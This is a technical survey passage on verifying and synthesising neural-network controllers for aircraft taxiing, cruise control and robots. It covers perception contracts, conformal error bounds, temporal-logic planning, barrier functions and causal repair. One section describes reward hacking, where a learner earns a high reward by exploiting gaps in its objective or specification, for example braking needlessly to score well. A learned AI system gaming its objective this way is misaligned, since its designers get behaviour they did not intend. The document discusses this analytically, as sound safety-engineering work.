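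Step 2 lets the extra numbers take any values at every control step, so the proof covers any sequence of generated pictures, including one that makes the network err in the same direction for many steps in a row.

However, step 3 does not track which steering angle goes with which state, so the computed sets grow too large, as they do with plain intervals. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) keeps that link and joins several control steps into one larger network. Even so, each TaxiNet picture contains 216,000 numbers, compared with 128 in the proof by Katz and colleagues. Closed-loop verification with pixel-level models remains difficult to scale, according to *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025).

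### Pictures the generator cannot produce

The proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce. One of the generators that Katz and colleagues trained produced only pictures taken between the dashes of the centreline, so a proof with it would not have covered pictures that contain a dash. They used a better one, but it produced flawed pictures when the extra numbers were near −1 or 1, the ends of their range. They therefore limited the numbers to between −0.8 and 0.8, which excludes 36% of the possible combinations from the proof.

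To measure how closely each generator can reproduce the training pictures, the verifier was used to find the generated picture closest to each one. A distance of 1 corresponds to changing one pixel from black to white. For the better generator, the worst match differed from its training picture only by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line.

This is a useful check, but a small distance doesn't guarantee that the network gives similar outputs for both pictures. A distance of 1, spread evenly over 128 pixels, changes each pixel by about 9% of its range. That is more than twenty times the 1/255 change often used in the neural network verification competition, where proving that an output stays stable is already hard. Katz and colleagues propose, as future work, adding noise to the generated pictures. A proof that covered every picture within a distance r of a generated one would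 also cover every training picture within that distance. It would still not cover rain or night-time, since no training picture shows them.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract is a bound on the network's error under which the rest of the loop is proved safe. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines it as a map M that assigns to each state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates. M(x) must contain every estimate the network can produce in state x within a specified range of environments. It must also be tight enough that the aircraft stays in a safe set R whenever the estimates stay in M(x).

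Suppose the controller removes 30% of the estimated offset at each step, while wind pushes the aircraft sideways by up to 0.6 m. If p is the true offset and e the error of the estimate, the next offset is

p − 0.3 · (p + e) + wind

If the contract limits the error to 3 m, the next offset is at most 0.7|p| + 0.9 + 0.6. An aircraft that starts within 5 m of the centreline stays within 5 m forever, because 0.7 · 5 + 1.5 = 5. The proof doesn't involve the network, so it holds for a network of any size.

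The contract can also be much looser in some states than in others. To keep the aircraft within 8 m, the error must stay below 6 m at the edge of the taxiway, but it could be almost 25 m on the centreline. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) makes the related point that some vision failures are more dangerous than others. It computes the states from which a vision-based controller ends in failure, without directly searching all possible images.

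Lin and colleagues apply their grid-based method to a taxiing controller whose position estimate has a bounded error. Because the steering rule is a simple formula, they can calculate the worst error in each state exactly. If the aircraft can leave the safe region, the calculation also gives the sequence of errors that causes it. They note that a bound can always be made large enough to contain every error, but a larger bound makes the analysis more conservative, so the proof may fail.

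Engineers test separately whether the network keeps the contract. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) adjusts a contract using both test data and the safety requirement. The paper applies this method to a landing aircraft and a drone flying through gates, with 6 and 12 state variables respectively. The method identifies conditions in which the vehicle is safe, and can also identify conditions that may cause it to violate the requirement, such as a low sun.

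### When the network breaks the contract

A network that satisfies its contract on 99% of images can still violate it during a run, because a run may involve hundreds of images. If each image has an independent 1% chance of causing a violation, a run of 200 images has an 87% chance of at least one, so the safety proof covers only 13% of runs.

A single violation isn't necessarily dangerous. In the example, an aircraft 5 m from the centreline that gets an estimate wrong by 10 m moves out to at most 7.1 m, still on the taxiway. A second such error immediately afterwards could take it off the taxiway, to 8.6 m. The contract proof doesn't distinguish these cases. Watson and colleagues object more generally that contracts can't quantify safety once the network breaks them.

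Some work uses the contract to correct the estimate during operation. If the contract bounds the error at 3 m, an estimated offset of 2 m means that the true offset is between −1 and 5 m, so a cautious controller could act as if it were 5 m. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* computes such a set of possible states and then applies a risk heuristic. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) learns a map from the estimate directly to an error bound, which the controller uses to compensate. Both methods give the controller more information, but they help only while the true error stays within the bound.

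Zheng and colleagues want the perception component to report "unknown" or "degraded" when its assumptions fail, instead of passing on a doubtful estimate as fact. This requires detecting the failure, for example by recognising unfamiliar images.

### Error bounds that vary with the state

Geng and colleagues give a probability that the network keeps the contract for a whole run. Their method uses conformal prediction and allows different error bounds in different parts of the state space, since a camera picture may blur at high speed, for example. It works as follows:

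1. Record complete runs with the real controller and network, including the true states.
2. Divide the state space into regions, and divide the permitted failure probability α among them.
3. For each region, take the largest error of each run while it was in that region. Conformal prediction turns these numbers into a bound for a new run.
4. Compute reachable sets, using each region's bound as the worst-case error there.

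With probability at least 1 − α, the errors in the new run stay within all the bounds, so the run stays inside the reachable sets. The runs must be exchangeable, but the errors within one run may depend on each other in any way, because each run contributes only its largest error in each region.

For taxiing, one might use a central region and an edge region and give each half of a 5% failure probability. Each region's bound then needs at least 39 calibration runs that enter that region. A good controller rarely takes the aircraft near the edge, so getting 39 runs that enter the edge region could require many more runs. Using more regions gives tighter bounds but leaves less data and less failure probability for each region. Changing the controller also changes which states the aircraft visits, so engineers would have to calibrate again.

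Geng and colleagues choose the regions with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and randomly changes the best divisions found so far. The algorithm favours divisions that give small bounds in regions that runs visit often and early in the run, when errors have more time to grow. The runs used to choose the regions should be separate from those used for calibration, since the algorithm would otherwise choose regions in which the calibration runs happen to have small errors.

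If a reachable set overlaps two regions, the tool has to follow each part as a separate branch, and the number of branches can grow quickly. Geng and colleagues merge similar branches, which saves time but makes the sets somewhat larger. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), which presents the first version of the method, covers only a simulated car that climbs out of a valley. The later version adds a tenth-scale racing car that senses its surroundings with a laser scanner. Both papers report much smaller reachable sets than those obtained with bounds that vary only over time.

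### A table of error probabilities

Păsăreanu and colleagues replace the camera and the network with a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network gives each answer for each true state. Here is a small invented example with 1,000 test pictures for each position:

| True position | Classified as left | Classified as centre | Classified as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 800 | 190 | 10 |
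| Centre | 50 | 900 | 50 |
| Right | 10 | 190 | 800 |

The controller moves the aircraft one position to the right if the network classifies it as "left", moves it one position to the left if the network classifies it as "right", and keeps it in place if the classification is "centre". An aircraft on the left therefore leaves the taxiway if the network classifies it as "right".

This defines a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. Left and right behave alike, so let c be the probability of being in the centre and s the probability of being on either side. After one more step,

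new c = 0.9c + 0.8s

new s = 0.1c + 0.19s

and the probability of having left the taxiway grows by 0.01s. Starting from the centre, this gives:

| Step | Centre | Side | Off the taxiway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.109 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.888 | 0.110 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.798 | 0.099 | 0.103 |

The aircraft has about a 10% chance of leaving the taxiway within 100 steps, although the network confuses left and right in only 1% of pictures from the sides.

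For TaxiNet, Păsăreanu and colleagues use five classes of offset, each 3.2 m wide, and three classes of heading. The aircraft is in an error state when it is more than 8 m from the centreline or more than 35 degrees off course. TaxiNet gives the right class for 62% of offsets and 70% of headings. The team analysed the chain with PRISM, a program that computes probabilities in such models, and 30 steps took less than 0.1 seconds. A hand calculation from their published code gives a 0.9% chance of leaving the taxiway and a 1.7% chance of turning too far over three moves from a centred, straight start.

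These probabilities are high partly because the model is coarse. A single turn moves the aircraft sideways by a whole class. An estimate that is off by 10 cm counts as an error if it crosses the border between two classes, while one that is off by 3 m can count as correct.

The counts also have sampling error. TaxiNet placed none of the 398 pictures from the far left on the right, but the true rate of this error could still be as high as about 0.75%. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also compute confidence intervals for the final probabilities. Their tool for this could handle only the four-step version of the model within two hours, and that analysis left out transitions with a count of zero. They say that TaxiNet doesn't confuse the two sides of the centreline, but their table contains eight pictures where it does. It confuses left and right headings much more often, classifying 211 of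 1,972 pictures of an aircraft pointing right as pointing left.

### Errors that last for many pictures

The chain assumes that the network's answer to each picture is drawn independently from the table. Real errors often last, because a shadow that misleads the network now will probably still be in view at the next step. In the small example, suppose a shadow makes a centred aircraft look as if it is on the right. The controller moves the aircraft to the left, where the same shadow may mislead the network again. If the chance of this second error is 10% instead of 1%, and the chance of a correct answer falls to match, the probability of leaving the taxiway within 100 steps rises from 10% to 67%. Test pictures taken separately would give the same confusion matrix in both cases.

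The independence assumption also affects the estimate of how often a safeguard in the TaxiNet study would abort. Păsăreanu and colleagues add a check on the network's internal values that rejects 17.9% of pictures. Heading accuracy is 76% on the accepted pictures, up from 70% without the check. The system takes a new picture after each rejection and aborts after ten rejections in a row. If each picture has an independent 17.9% chance of rejection, the system aborts about three times in 100 million attempts. But a picture taken a moment later shows almost the same scene, so the rejections may not be independent. In the extreme case where every picture after a first rejection is also rejected, the system would abort on 17.9% of attempts.

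Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that images are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and call relaxing this assumption challenging but important. Watson and colleagues relax it for lasting conditions such as lighting, using separate tables for bright and dark TaxiNet images. Heading accuracy was 91.25% in bright light and 53.87% in the dark. Among dark images taken from a centred aircraft pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet classified 499 correctly and 621 as centred but pointing left.

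They then computed the probability of an error state over two periods of 20 steps each. They assumed that the aircraft starts centred and straight with at least 90% probability, and the figures are for the worst case under that assumption.

| First period, second period | Probability of an error state |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
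| Mixed, mixed | 30.7% |

"Mixed" uses a single table for all images, as if the light could change at every step. Its result is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one.

The method summarises each period by a matrix A and a list b. A contains the probabilities of moving from each safe state to each other safe state during the period. b contains the probability of an error from each starting state. Two periods in sequence combine into the matrix A₁A₂ and the list b₁ + A₁b₂, so a long run needs no new analysis. For one step of the small example, b is 0 in the centre and 0.01 at the side. The formula gives 0 + 0.1 · 0.01 = 0.001 for two steps from the centre, as in the table above.

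If nobody knows the order of bright and dark periods in advance, a further rule gives an upper bound. Suppose each kind of period has an error probability of at most ε from any start that meets some condition, and the aircraft still meets that condition afterwards if it has avoided an error. Then k periods in any order have an error probability of at most

1 − (1 − ε)^k

For bright periods alone, Watson and colleagues prove this with ε = 0.01, so the probability of an error over ten periods is below 10%. When dark periods are allowed, their example uses ε = 0.306, and the upper bound on that probability is 84% after five periods.

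Within a period, the model still draws each picture independently, so it can't represent a shadow that lasts three steps. Watson and colleagues say their error probabilities should be treated with caution because the models are high-level abstractions. One could add the shadow as another condition, but only after someone has identified it and collected pictures of it. The bounds of Geng and colleagues don't require a list of conditions, because they use the largest error from each complete run. They do require recordings of whole runs, since separate pictures don't show how long an error lasts.

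## How is a neural controller built to meet a timed requirement?

Most of the methods described so far check a finished controller. Engineers can also start from the STL formula and build a controller to satisfy it. If they have a simple model of the plant, a solver can compute suitable commands directly. Otherwise, a network can learn from simulated runs which commands lead to a high robustness value. Only some of these methods guarantee that the controller satisfies the formula, and each guarantee holds only under certain conditions.

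### Planning with a solver

Model predictive control plans the commands for the next few seconds, applies only the first, measures the new state and plans again. Raman, Donzé and colleagues (2017) make an STL formula part of the planning problem in *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. Their method needs a plant model made of linear equations and on/off switches, so the model of the cruise control car has to leave out air drag. The margins m₀, …, m₅ at seconds 0 to 5 are then linear functions of the planned commands, and the solver searches for the plan with the highest robustness value r.

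For always[0,5] (m ≥ 0), the constraints are

r ≤ m_k for every k from 0 to 5

Because the solver maximizes r, r equals the lowest margin at the solution. The constraints are linear, so solvers handle them quickly. Raman and colleagues prove that a formula made only of linear predicates, "and" and "always" never makes the planning problem harder than linear constraints would.

For eventually[3,5] (m ≥ 15), the solver must also choose the second at which the car recovers:

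r ≤ m_k − 15 + M · (1 − p_k) for k = 3, 4, 5

p₃ + p₄ + p₅ = 1

Each p_k is 0 or 1, and M is a very large number. If p₄ = 1, the constraint for second 4 is r ≤ m₄ − 15, and the other two are too loose to matter. The best choice of p therefore gives the largest of the three values. These yes-or-no variables turn the problem into a mixed-integer program. (The published version adds constraints that make r exact even when the solver is not maximising it, which costs binary variables for "always" too.)

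The number of binary variables grows quickly when operators are nested. For example, with a reading every 0.1 seconds, the inner part of the formula always[0,2] (if m < 10 then eventually[0,3] m ≥ 15) must hold at 21 moments. The solver can satisfy it at each moment in 32 ways, either with m ≥ 10 at that moment or with m ≥ 15 at one of 31 readings. This takes 672 binary variables, each of which doubles the solver's work in the worst case. Raman and colleagues also give a smaller encoding that only records whether each predicate is true at each reading. It needs 72 binary variables here and finds a plan that satisfies the formula, but it doesn't measure the margin by which the plan does so.

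They compared the two encodings on four short formulas over 30 time steps, with no plant dynamics. On the hardest formula, which has two "eventually" operators inside a third, the solver took 0.22 seconds with the true-or-false encoding and 238.6 seconds with the encoding that computes the robustness value. The other three formulas took less than 0.14 seconds with either encoding.

When the requirement is that a formula with a time limit must always hold, Raman and colleagues prove that the run satisfies it if the solver finds a plan at every step. Each new plan includes the recent past, so a deadline that started running two seconds ago still applies. The proof covers the discrete-time model and assumes an exact forecast of all disturbances over the planning horizon, such as how hard the lead car will brake in the cruise control example. If no plan exists, engineers can allow r to fall slightly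 below zero and accept a small violation.

*Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Smith and Leahy, 2026) replaces the mixed-integer program with a problem for an SMT solver, which combines logical reasoning with arithmetic. The solver accepts "and", "or" and the temporal operators almost unchanged. The plant is a map on which robots travel between places in fixed times, and the robustness value is the number of robots a place has beyond the number required. On 720 random problems, the SMT solver Z3 finished 679 before the time limit, compared with 471 for the open-source mixed-integer solver SCIP and 695 for the commercial solver Gurobi.

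Z3 was 50% to 96% faster than SCIP but slower than Gurobi. It did relatively better over long horizons and worse with many robots, because the encoding tracks each robot separately. When Smith and Leahy blocked a route that the plan used, Z3 usually found a new plan in less than half the time it took to find the first. They leave other kinds of plant to future work, so the method can't yet plan accelerations for a car.

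Neither method produces a neural network, but a network can learn to imitate the plans, so that the slow computation happens before deployment. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which a recurrent network learned to copy trajectories that satisfied an STL formula. The network's own trajectories were not guaranteed to satisfy the formula, so a separate filter had to correct its commands during operation.

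### Why a robustness reward needs memory

Reinforcement learning tries out commands in a simulator and adjusts the network to make commands followed by high rewards more likely. It needs no equations for the plant. Standard algorithms assume that the reward depends only on the current state and command. Using the robustness value as the reward would break this assumption, because it depends on the whole run.

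A network that receives only the current state can't distinguish a run that has missed its deadline from one that can still meet it. Suppose two runs of the car are in the same state at second 4, with a margin of 12 metres. In the first run, the margin fell below 10 at second 1 and has not reached 15 since, so the car has just missed its three-second deadline. In the second run, the margin fell below 10 at second 2, so the car has one second left and a command can still bring the margin back to 15 in time.

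One remedy is to give the network all past states as input. For the cruise control car, that is about 300 numbers after five seconds (six variables at fifty control steps), and the input grows with the horizon. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) stores only the information still needed to evaluate the formula. It translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that moves between a few positions as readings arrive. Each time a deadline starts running, the machine adds an entry with its own clock to a list. The network receives this list along with the current state, and the reward depends only on the list.

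Their example includes the rule that a robot must return within one time unit whenever it leaves the region from 3 to 5. The machine treats readings near the edge as uncertain. At 3.1, just inside, it counts the robot as 60% inside and 40% outside. Half of the outside share starts a clock, and the other half keeps watching for later departures. The table follows three readings, with a maximum reward of 0.1 per step:

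| Time | Position | No deadline running | Clock running | Returned in time | Too late | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 1.2 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The reward is 0.1 times the sum of the "no deadline running" and "returned in time" shares. The share that is too late never adds to the reward again, so the reward stays slightly lower even though the robot never actually left the region. This encourages the network to keep the robot away from the edge.

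Bozkurt and colleagues prove that if a controller's expected total reward is 1, the maximum, it satisfies the formula with probability 1. But a total of 1 requires the full reward at every step, including the first. A task such as "reach the first target, then the second" gives less than the full reward until the robot has reached both targets, so no controller can achieve a total of 1 and the theorem never applies. We can conclude little from a total below 1, because the machine averages the rewards for the parts of a formula joined by "and". A robot that stays safe but never visits its targets would receive part of the reward in every run without ever satisfying the formula.

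Bozkurt and colleagues tested the method on five simulated systems, from a cart with a pole to a robotic hand. In each, a position had to go above 3 and then below −3 while staying between −6 and 6. A harder version also required the position to return to the middle within 30 steps of each visit. After at most 400,000 training steps, controllers trained with the reward machine reached a satisfaction rate of 1 on the easier task. Bozkurt and colleagues call their rates on the harder task optimal or near-optimal. The comparison networks were trained with the robustness value as reward and given either 5, 50 or 500 past readings or a learned memory. They did comparably well on the easier task in only one of the five systems, and did much worse on the harder task than on the easier one.

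The networks given 500 readings had enough information, since 500 readings cover a whole episode, but they did not learn to use it. The comparison changes both the memory and the reward, though, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. A variant of the reward machine that treated every reading as certain satisfied the formulas about as often, but with smaller margins.

Each satisfaction rate comes from 100 test episodes, so even a perfect score is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3% at 95% confidence. The published learning curves are also averages of the best results among several neighbouring tests, so they can hide an occasional bad result.

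### Training by gradients

If the plant's equations are known and differentiable, training can use them directly. A program simulates a run and computes a smooth version of the robustness value. It then applies the chain rule backwards through the formula, the plant and the network to calculate how a small change to each weight would change that value.

The backward pass goes through every control step, so gradients can vanish or explode over long horizons. Over fifty steps, a gradient multiplied by 0.9 at each step shrinks to 0.5% of its original size by the time it reaches the start of the run, while one multiplied by 1.1 grows by a factor of 117. Bozkurt and colleagues list both problems among the drawbacks of this approach.

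Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary network this way for comparison. The network sets a simulated robot's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The robot must reach one region within 2 seconds and another between 2 and 5 seconds, and must avoid two obstacles throughout. The trained network brought the robot to both regions in the right order, but several of ten sample runs went through an obstacle.

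Liu and colleagues note that a network trained on robustness values can still violate its formula. Training may stop at a local optimum, or the network may satisfy the formula on its training runs but fail from a new starting state. Gradient training therefore pushes a network toward satisfying its formula but can't guarantee that it will, even when the robustness value is smooth and always has the right sign.

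### When the highest value is the wrong behaviour

A controller can have a high average robustness value and still violate the formula often. Suppose controller A satisfies the formula by 1 metre in every run, while B satisfies it by 15 metres in 60% of runs and violates it by 5 metres in the rest. The averages are 1 and 7 metres, so B scores higher when training on the average, even though it fails in 40% of runs. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore use the probability of satisfaction as the objective instead of the expected robustness value.

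A controller can meet the requirement with a high value and still behave in a way nobody wanted. In the worst starting corner of the cruise control benchmark, the margin at second 0 is 79 − 10 − 1.4 · 30.2 = 26.7 m. The value of the distance rule is the lowest margin during the run, so it cannot exceed 26.7. A follower that holds its speed gets 15.2. A follower that brakes gently, at a constant command of −0.7 m/s², gets the maximum of 26.7, and so does one that makes an emergency stop. Training on this value would teach the car to brake unnecessarily and would not penalise it for stopping on the motorway.

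The formula does not require the car to make progress. A designer could add the requirement that speed stay above 25 m/s. The follower starts at 30.2 m/s, so the value of the conjunction is at most 5.2. Holding speed reaches that maximum, and any braking lowers the value. This fixes the problem here, but it depends on the choice of 25 and on comparing metres with metres per second.

In their survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) say that one risk of ordinary reward functions is reward hacking, in which a learner earns a high reward without doing what its designers intended. They present formal specifications as a remedy for such weaknesses. A formula makes the requirement explicit and lets people inspect it, but a learner can exploit a gap in a formula just as it can in a hand-written reward.

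### Barrier functions with a deadline

A network can also have a final layer that changes any command that would break the requirement. The layer relies on a control barrier function b, which must stay at or above zero. At each control step, it solves a quadratic program to find the command closest to the network's proposal for which

b′ ≥ −α · b

where α is a positive number. This is the barrier condition used earlier for proofs, except that it now restricts the command instead of checking a finished controller. Lindemann and Dimarogonas proposed such functions for STL tasks in 2018. A deadline becomes a barrier that tightens over time.

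Suppose a robot on a straight track starts 10 m from a target and must come within 1 m of it in five seconds. It can set its speed v towards the target to anything up to 2 m/s. Let d be its distance from the target, and let

b = 11 − 2.1t − d

To keep b at or above zero, the robot must stay within 11 m at the start, within 6.8 m after two seconds and within 0.5 m after five. Since b′ = v − 2.1, the condition with α = 1 is v ≥ 2.1 − b. The robot starts with b = 1, so it must move at 1.1 m/s or faster.

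If the network's speed is always too low, the layer raises it only to the minimum the condition requires, and b shrinks like e^(−t). After 2.3 seconds, b has fallen to 0.1 and the condition begins to require more than 2 m/s. The quadratic program then has no solution, although the robot is 6.1 m away and could still arrive in time at full speed. A gentler barrier, 10.5 − 1.95t − d, avoids this because it never requires more than 1.95 m/s.

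Liu and colleagues' controller, BarrierNet, learns such choices. One network uses the starting state to set how each barrier tightens. A second outputs proposed commands, and a third adjusts α during the run. The quadratic program is differentiable, so gradients can pass through it to train all three networks. For the robot with acceleration commands, the method applies the barrier condition twice, first to b and then to b′ + αb, because an acceleration does not change the position immediately.

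The method covers formulas that join "always" and "eventually" parts with "and". Each part can contain several predicates, but no "or", no "until" and no temporal operator inside another. The method therefore cannot handle the rule that the car must recover within three seconds whenever the gap gets short. Regions to reach or avoid at later times must also have smooth, convex shapes, such as ellipses.

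Liu and colleagues prove that the robot satisfies the formula if the quadratic program has a solution at all times. They also give a condition that guarantees a solution, but BarrierNet doesn't enforce it. Instead, the training objective includes this condition and the limits on the commands, which makes a solution more likely but doesn't guarantee one. In the experiments, after an initial warm-up, the command limits appeared only in this objective, not as hard constraints. That makes the program easier to solve, but the layer can then return a command the motors can't carry out.

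On the task with two regions and two obstacles, the complete BarrierNet reached an average robustness value of about 0.7. A version without the feasibility terms reached about 0.6 and sometimes broke the command limits during training. A third version, which kept α fixed during each run, reached 0.45, and several of its ten sample runs went through an obstacle. The theorem rules this out, so one of its conditions must have failed. For example, it assumes that the controller reacts continuously, but the simulated controller updates its command every 0.1 seconds.

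All ten sample runs of the complete version satisfied the formula, which shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 26% of runs fail.

### Training a network that is easy to prove safe

A controller may satisfy its requirement even if no verification tool can prove it. The 2026 ARCH-COMP contest included a navigation benchmark with two networks for the same task, one trained normally and one trained on sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. CROWN-Reach took 135 and 22 seconds, and JuliaReach could verify only the second. Since two tools verified both networks, the normally trained one was also safe, but training on sets of states made the proof easier.

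Training on sets replaces each training state with a small box of states. A program encloses everything the network could do from that box, and the training objective penalises wide enclosures. The width depends on the controller. In the earlier one-variable system x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.1u(k), plain intervals grow over 20 steps to 6.7 times their initial width with the controller u = −x, but only to 2.7 times with the gentler u = −0.5x. The gentler controller also drives the state to zero more slowly, since the true set shrinks to 0.36 of its initial width instead of 0.12.

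If width were the only objective, the best controller in this example would be u = 0, which does nothing. The penalty therefore has to compete with a term for the actual task. Shen and Chou use the sum

tracking error + λ · log(1 + total width of the reachable sets)

where λ sets how much the width counts. They compute the sets with Taylor models and CROWN in a form that allows gradients to flow from the width back to the network's weights. Very wide sets early in training would make this unstable, so training begins with a single step and gradually extends the horizon.

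The method was applied to a quadrotor and to a robot that pushes a T-shaped block, with 1,000 random boxes of starting states. Performance fell only slightly, and the reachable sets became much tighter. Long horizons remained difficult. In tests of the quadrotor controller over up to five times the original horizon, the reachable sets were infinitely large in 42% of cases. Splitting the starting boxes reduced this to 24%.

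Such training guarantees nothing until a tool has verified the finished network.

### Retraining on counterexamples

Falsification and training can also alternate. The starting state of each violating run is added to the training data, training continues until the network meets the requirement from that state, and the search starts again. The methods that train a controller together with its Lyapunov function use the same loop, but they search for individual states that violate the Lyapunov conditions instead of whole runs that violate the requirement.

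Without the falsifier, training may rarely include a failure. With the faulty cruise controller that always commands +1 m/s², most batches of 100 random starts contain no violation, and in the others one or two violations barely change the average. A falsifier can supply as many violating starts as needed. However, if they make up half of every batch, dangerous starts are much more common in training than in ordinary traffic, and the network may become too cautious when driving in it.

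Correcting one failure can also create another, because the controller uses the same weights in every state. Training that reduces the commanded acceleration at short gaps may also change it at long gaps. The training data therefore has to keep the old counterexamples as well as ordinary initial states, and the search for counterexamples has to cover the whole space again after each round of training.

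Solver-based planning uses a similar loop to handle unknown disturbances. The planner finds commands that work for a short list of disturbances, then a second search looks for a disturbance that makes those commands fail and adds it to the list. Smith and Leahy note that this avoids encoding every case in advance but gives up completeness, so the method may miss a plan that exists.

The final network's guarantee depends on how the loop ends. If the loop stops because a falsifier reached its simulation limit, violations may remain. If a sound verifier searches for violations and reports that none exist, the network satisfies the formula from every starting state in the model. The loop may never end if the network is too small to satisfy the formula everywhere or if no controller could.

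## How can a violation be explained?

A falsifier returns a failing run, and retraining on that run may remove the failure without anyone learning what went wrong. To correct a design, engineers want to know which part of the trace violated the formula, which component was responsible, what change would have avoided the violation, and what separates failing runs from good ones. Answering one of these questions may not help with another. For example, knowing that the car's margin was a metre too short at second 5 locates the failure in the trace, but the mistake may have been an acceleration three seconds earlier.

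### Locating the failure in the trace

Consider the rule that the car must recover within three seconds whenever the gap gets short, always[0,2] (if m < 10 then eventually[0,3] m ≥ 15), on this invented run:

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin m (m) | 18 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

The robustness value is −1. To find where it comes from, a program goes down through the formula and follows the part that supplied the minimum or maximum at each operator:

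1. "Always" takes the smallest of the values at seconds 0, 1 and 2, which are 8, 2 and −1. Second 2 decides.
2. At second 2, the rule holds if m ≥ 10 or if the car recovers in time. The values are 8 − 10 = −2 and −1, and the larger one decides, which is the recovery.
3. "Eventually" takes the largest value of m − 15 at seconds 2 to 5, which are −7, −9, −6 and −1. Second 5 decides.

The car was therefore recovering but was still one metre short at its deadline.

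The reading at second 5 proves the violation only in combination with earlier readings. If the margin had been 16 at second 4, the run would have passed regardless of the margin at second 5. Ferrère, Maler and Ničković addressed this in 2015 with temporal implicants. In ordinary logic, an implicant is a partial list of facts that is enough to settle whether a formula is true. A temporal implicant is such a list for a trace, with each fact tied to a particular moment. Here, the violation follows from m < 10 at second 2 and m < 15 at seconds 3, 4 and 5. The readings at seconds 0 and 1 don't matter, but all four of these facts are needed, because a run that met only three of them could still pass.

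A program can find such a list by going down the formula again. If an operator takes a minimum, one failing part explains the failure, but if it takes a maximum, every part must have failed and the explanation has to include them all. A violated "always" over an hour can therefore be explained by a single moment, while a violated "eventually" needs the whole hour. If an "always" fails at several moments, each explains the violation equally well, and the program has to choose one.

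Implicants use only the truth of each predicate, so they do not depend on units. However, changing from m/s to km/h can make the path through the minimums and maximums lead to a different part of the formula.

### Testing which component was responsible

To test whether a component caused a violation, engineers can replace its output with a reference output and rerun the system. They have to rerun the whole loop because the corrected output changes every later state. The reference might be the true distance for a sensing network, or a trusted conventional controller's output for a learned controller. If the violation disappears, the component was a but-for cause, meaning that the violation would not have happened without its original output.

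The test fails when either of two faults would have caused the violation on its own. Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 40 m ahead and must stop at least 5 m before it. The sensing network detects the obstacle only when it is 20 m away, and the controller brakes at 5 m/s² instead of 8 m/s². Stopping takes 40 m at 5 m/s² and 25 m at 8 m/s², so correcting only one of the faults would not prevent the violation.

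| Sensing | Braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Faulty | Collision |
| Corrected | Faulty | Stops at the obstacle, 5 m too late |
| Faulty | Corrected | Collision |
| Corrected | Corrected | Stops 15 m before the obstacle |

Correcting either component alone does not prevent the violation, so the but-for test identifies neither as a cause. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an actual cause avoids this problem by allowing the circumstances to change. Roughly, a component's behaviour is a cause if there are circumstances in which the violation still happens with that behaviour and does not happen without it. The cause must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets this condition. In the example, the changed circumstance is that the brakes are corrected. The car still crashes, but correcting the sensing as well prevents the crash, so the sensing fault is a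 cause. By the same argument with the roles exchanged, the braking fault is also a cause.

Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, apply this definition inside a single network, treating its response to each small range of inputs as a separate variable. Their method works as follows:

1. Divide the inputs and outputs into cells, and replace the network with a table that assigns an output cell to each input cell. Shrink the cells until the table reproduces the violation.
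2. Draw random tables until one satisfies the requirement in simulation.
3. Move the entries of that table back towards the original one step at a time, keeping each step that leaves the requirement satisfied. The entries that still differ at the end are the cause, and the final table is a repair.

Lu and colleagues tested their method on the mountain car, which has to swing back and forth to climb out of a valley within 110 steps. The table had 252 input cells and 20 output cells. The search found three working tables, and the car also reached its goal with each of them after step 3 of the method. In the first table, 153 of the 252 entries still differed from the original, and Lu and colleagues report these 153 responses as the cause of the violation.

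That set of 153 changes can't be minimal, because a run of at most 110 steps uses at most 110 table entries. At least 43 of the changes therefore had no effect on the repaired run, and undoing them would leave a smaller set that repairs it equally well. The search may have kept them because it goes through the table only once, and an entry that mattered when it was checked can become irrelevant after later changes. An engineer would learn little about what the controller was doing wrong even from a minimal set of a hundred entries.

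If 3,838 random tables in a row fail, Lu and colleagues conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a thousand would succeed, and they take this as evidence that the cause lies outside the network. This evidence is weak, because good controllers are rare among random tables even when the controller is at fault. They acknowledge that a tiny share of such a large space can still contain many repairs, and that their repair covers only one starting state and may cause violations from others.

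### From one repaired run to many

*Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023), by the same team, addresses that last problem. The method divides the starting states into regions and uses the tool Verisig to find which are provably safe. It then randomly changes the network's weights to raise the robustness value in failing regions. It rejects any change that makes a sampled run from a protected region fail, and it runs Verisig again at the end. The table shows the number of regions before and after repair, with 100 sampled starts per region.

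| | Underwater vehicle | Mountain car |
|---|---|---|
| Proved safe | 141 → 173 | 366 → 469 |
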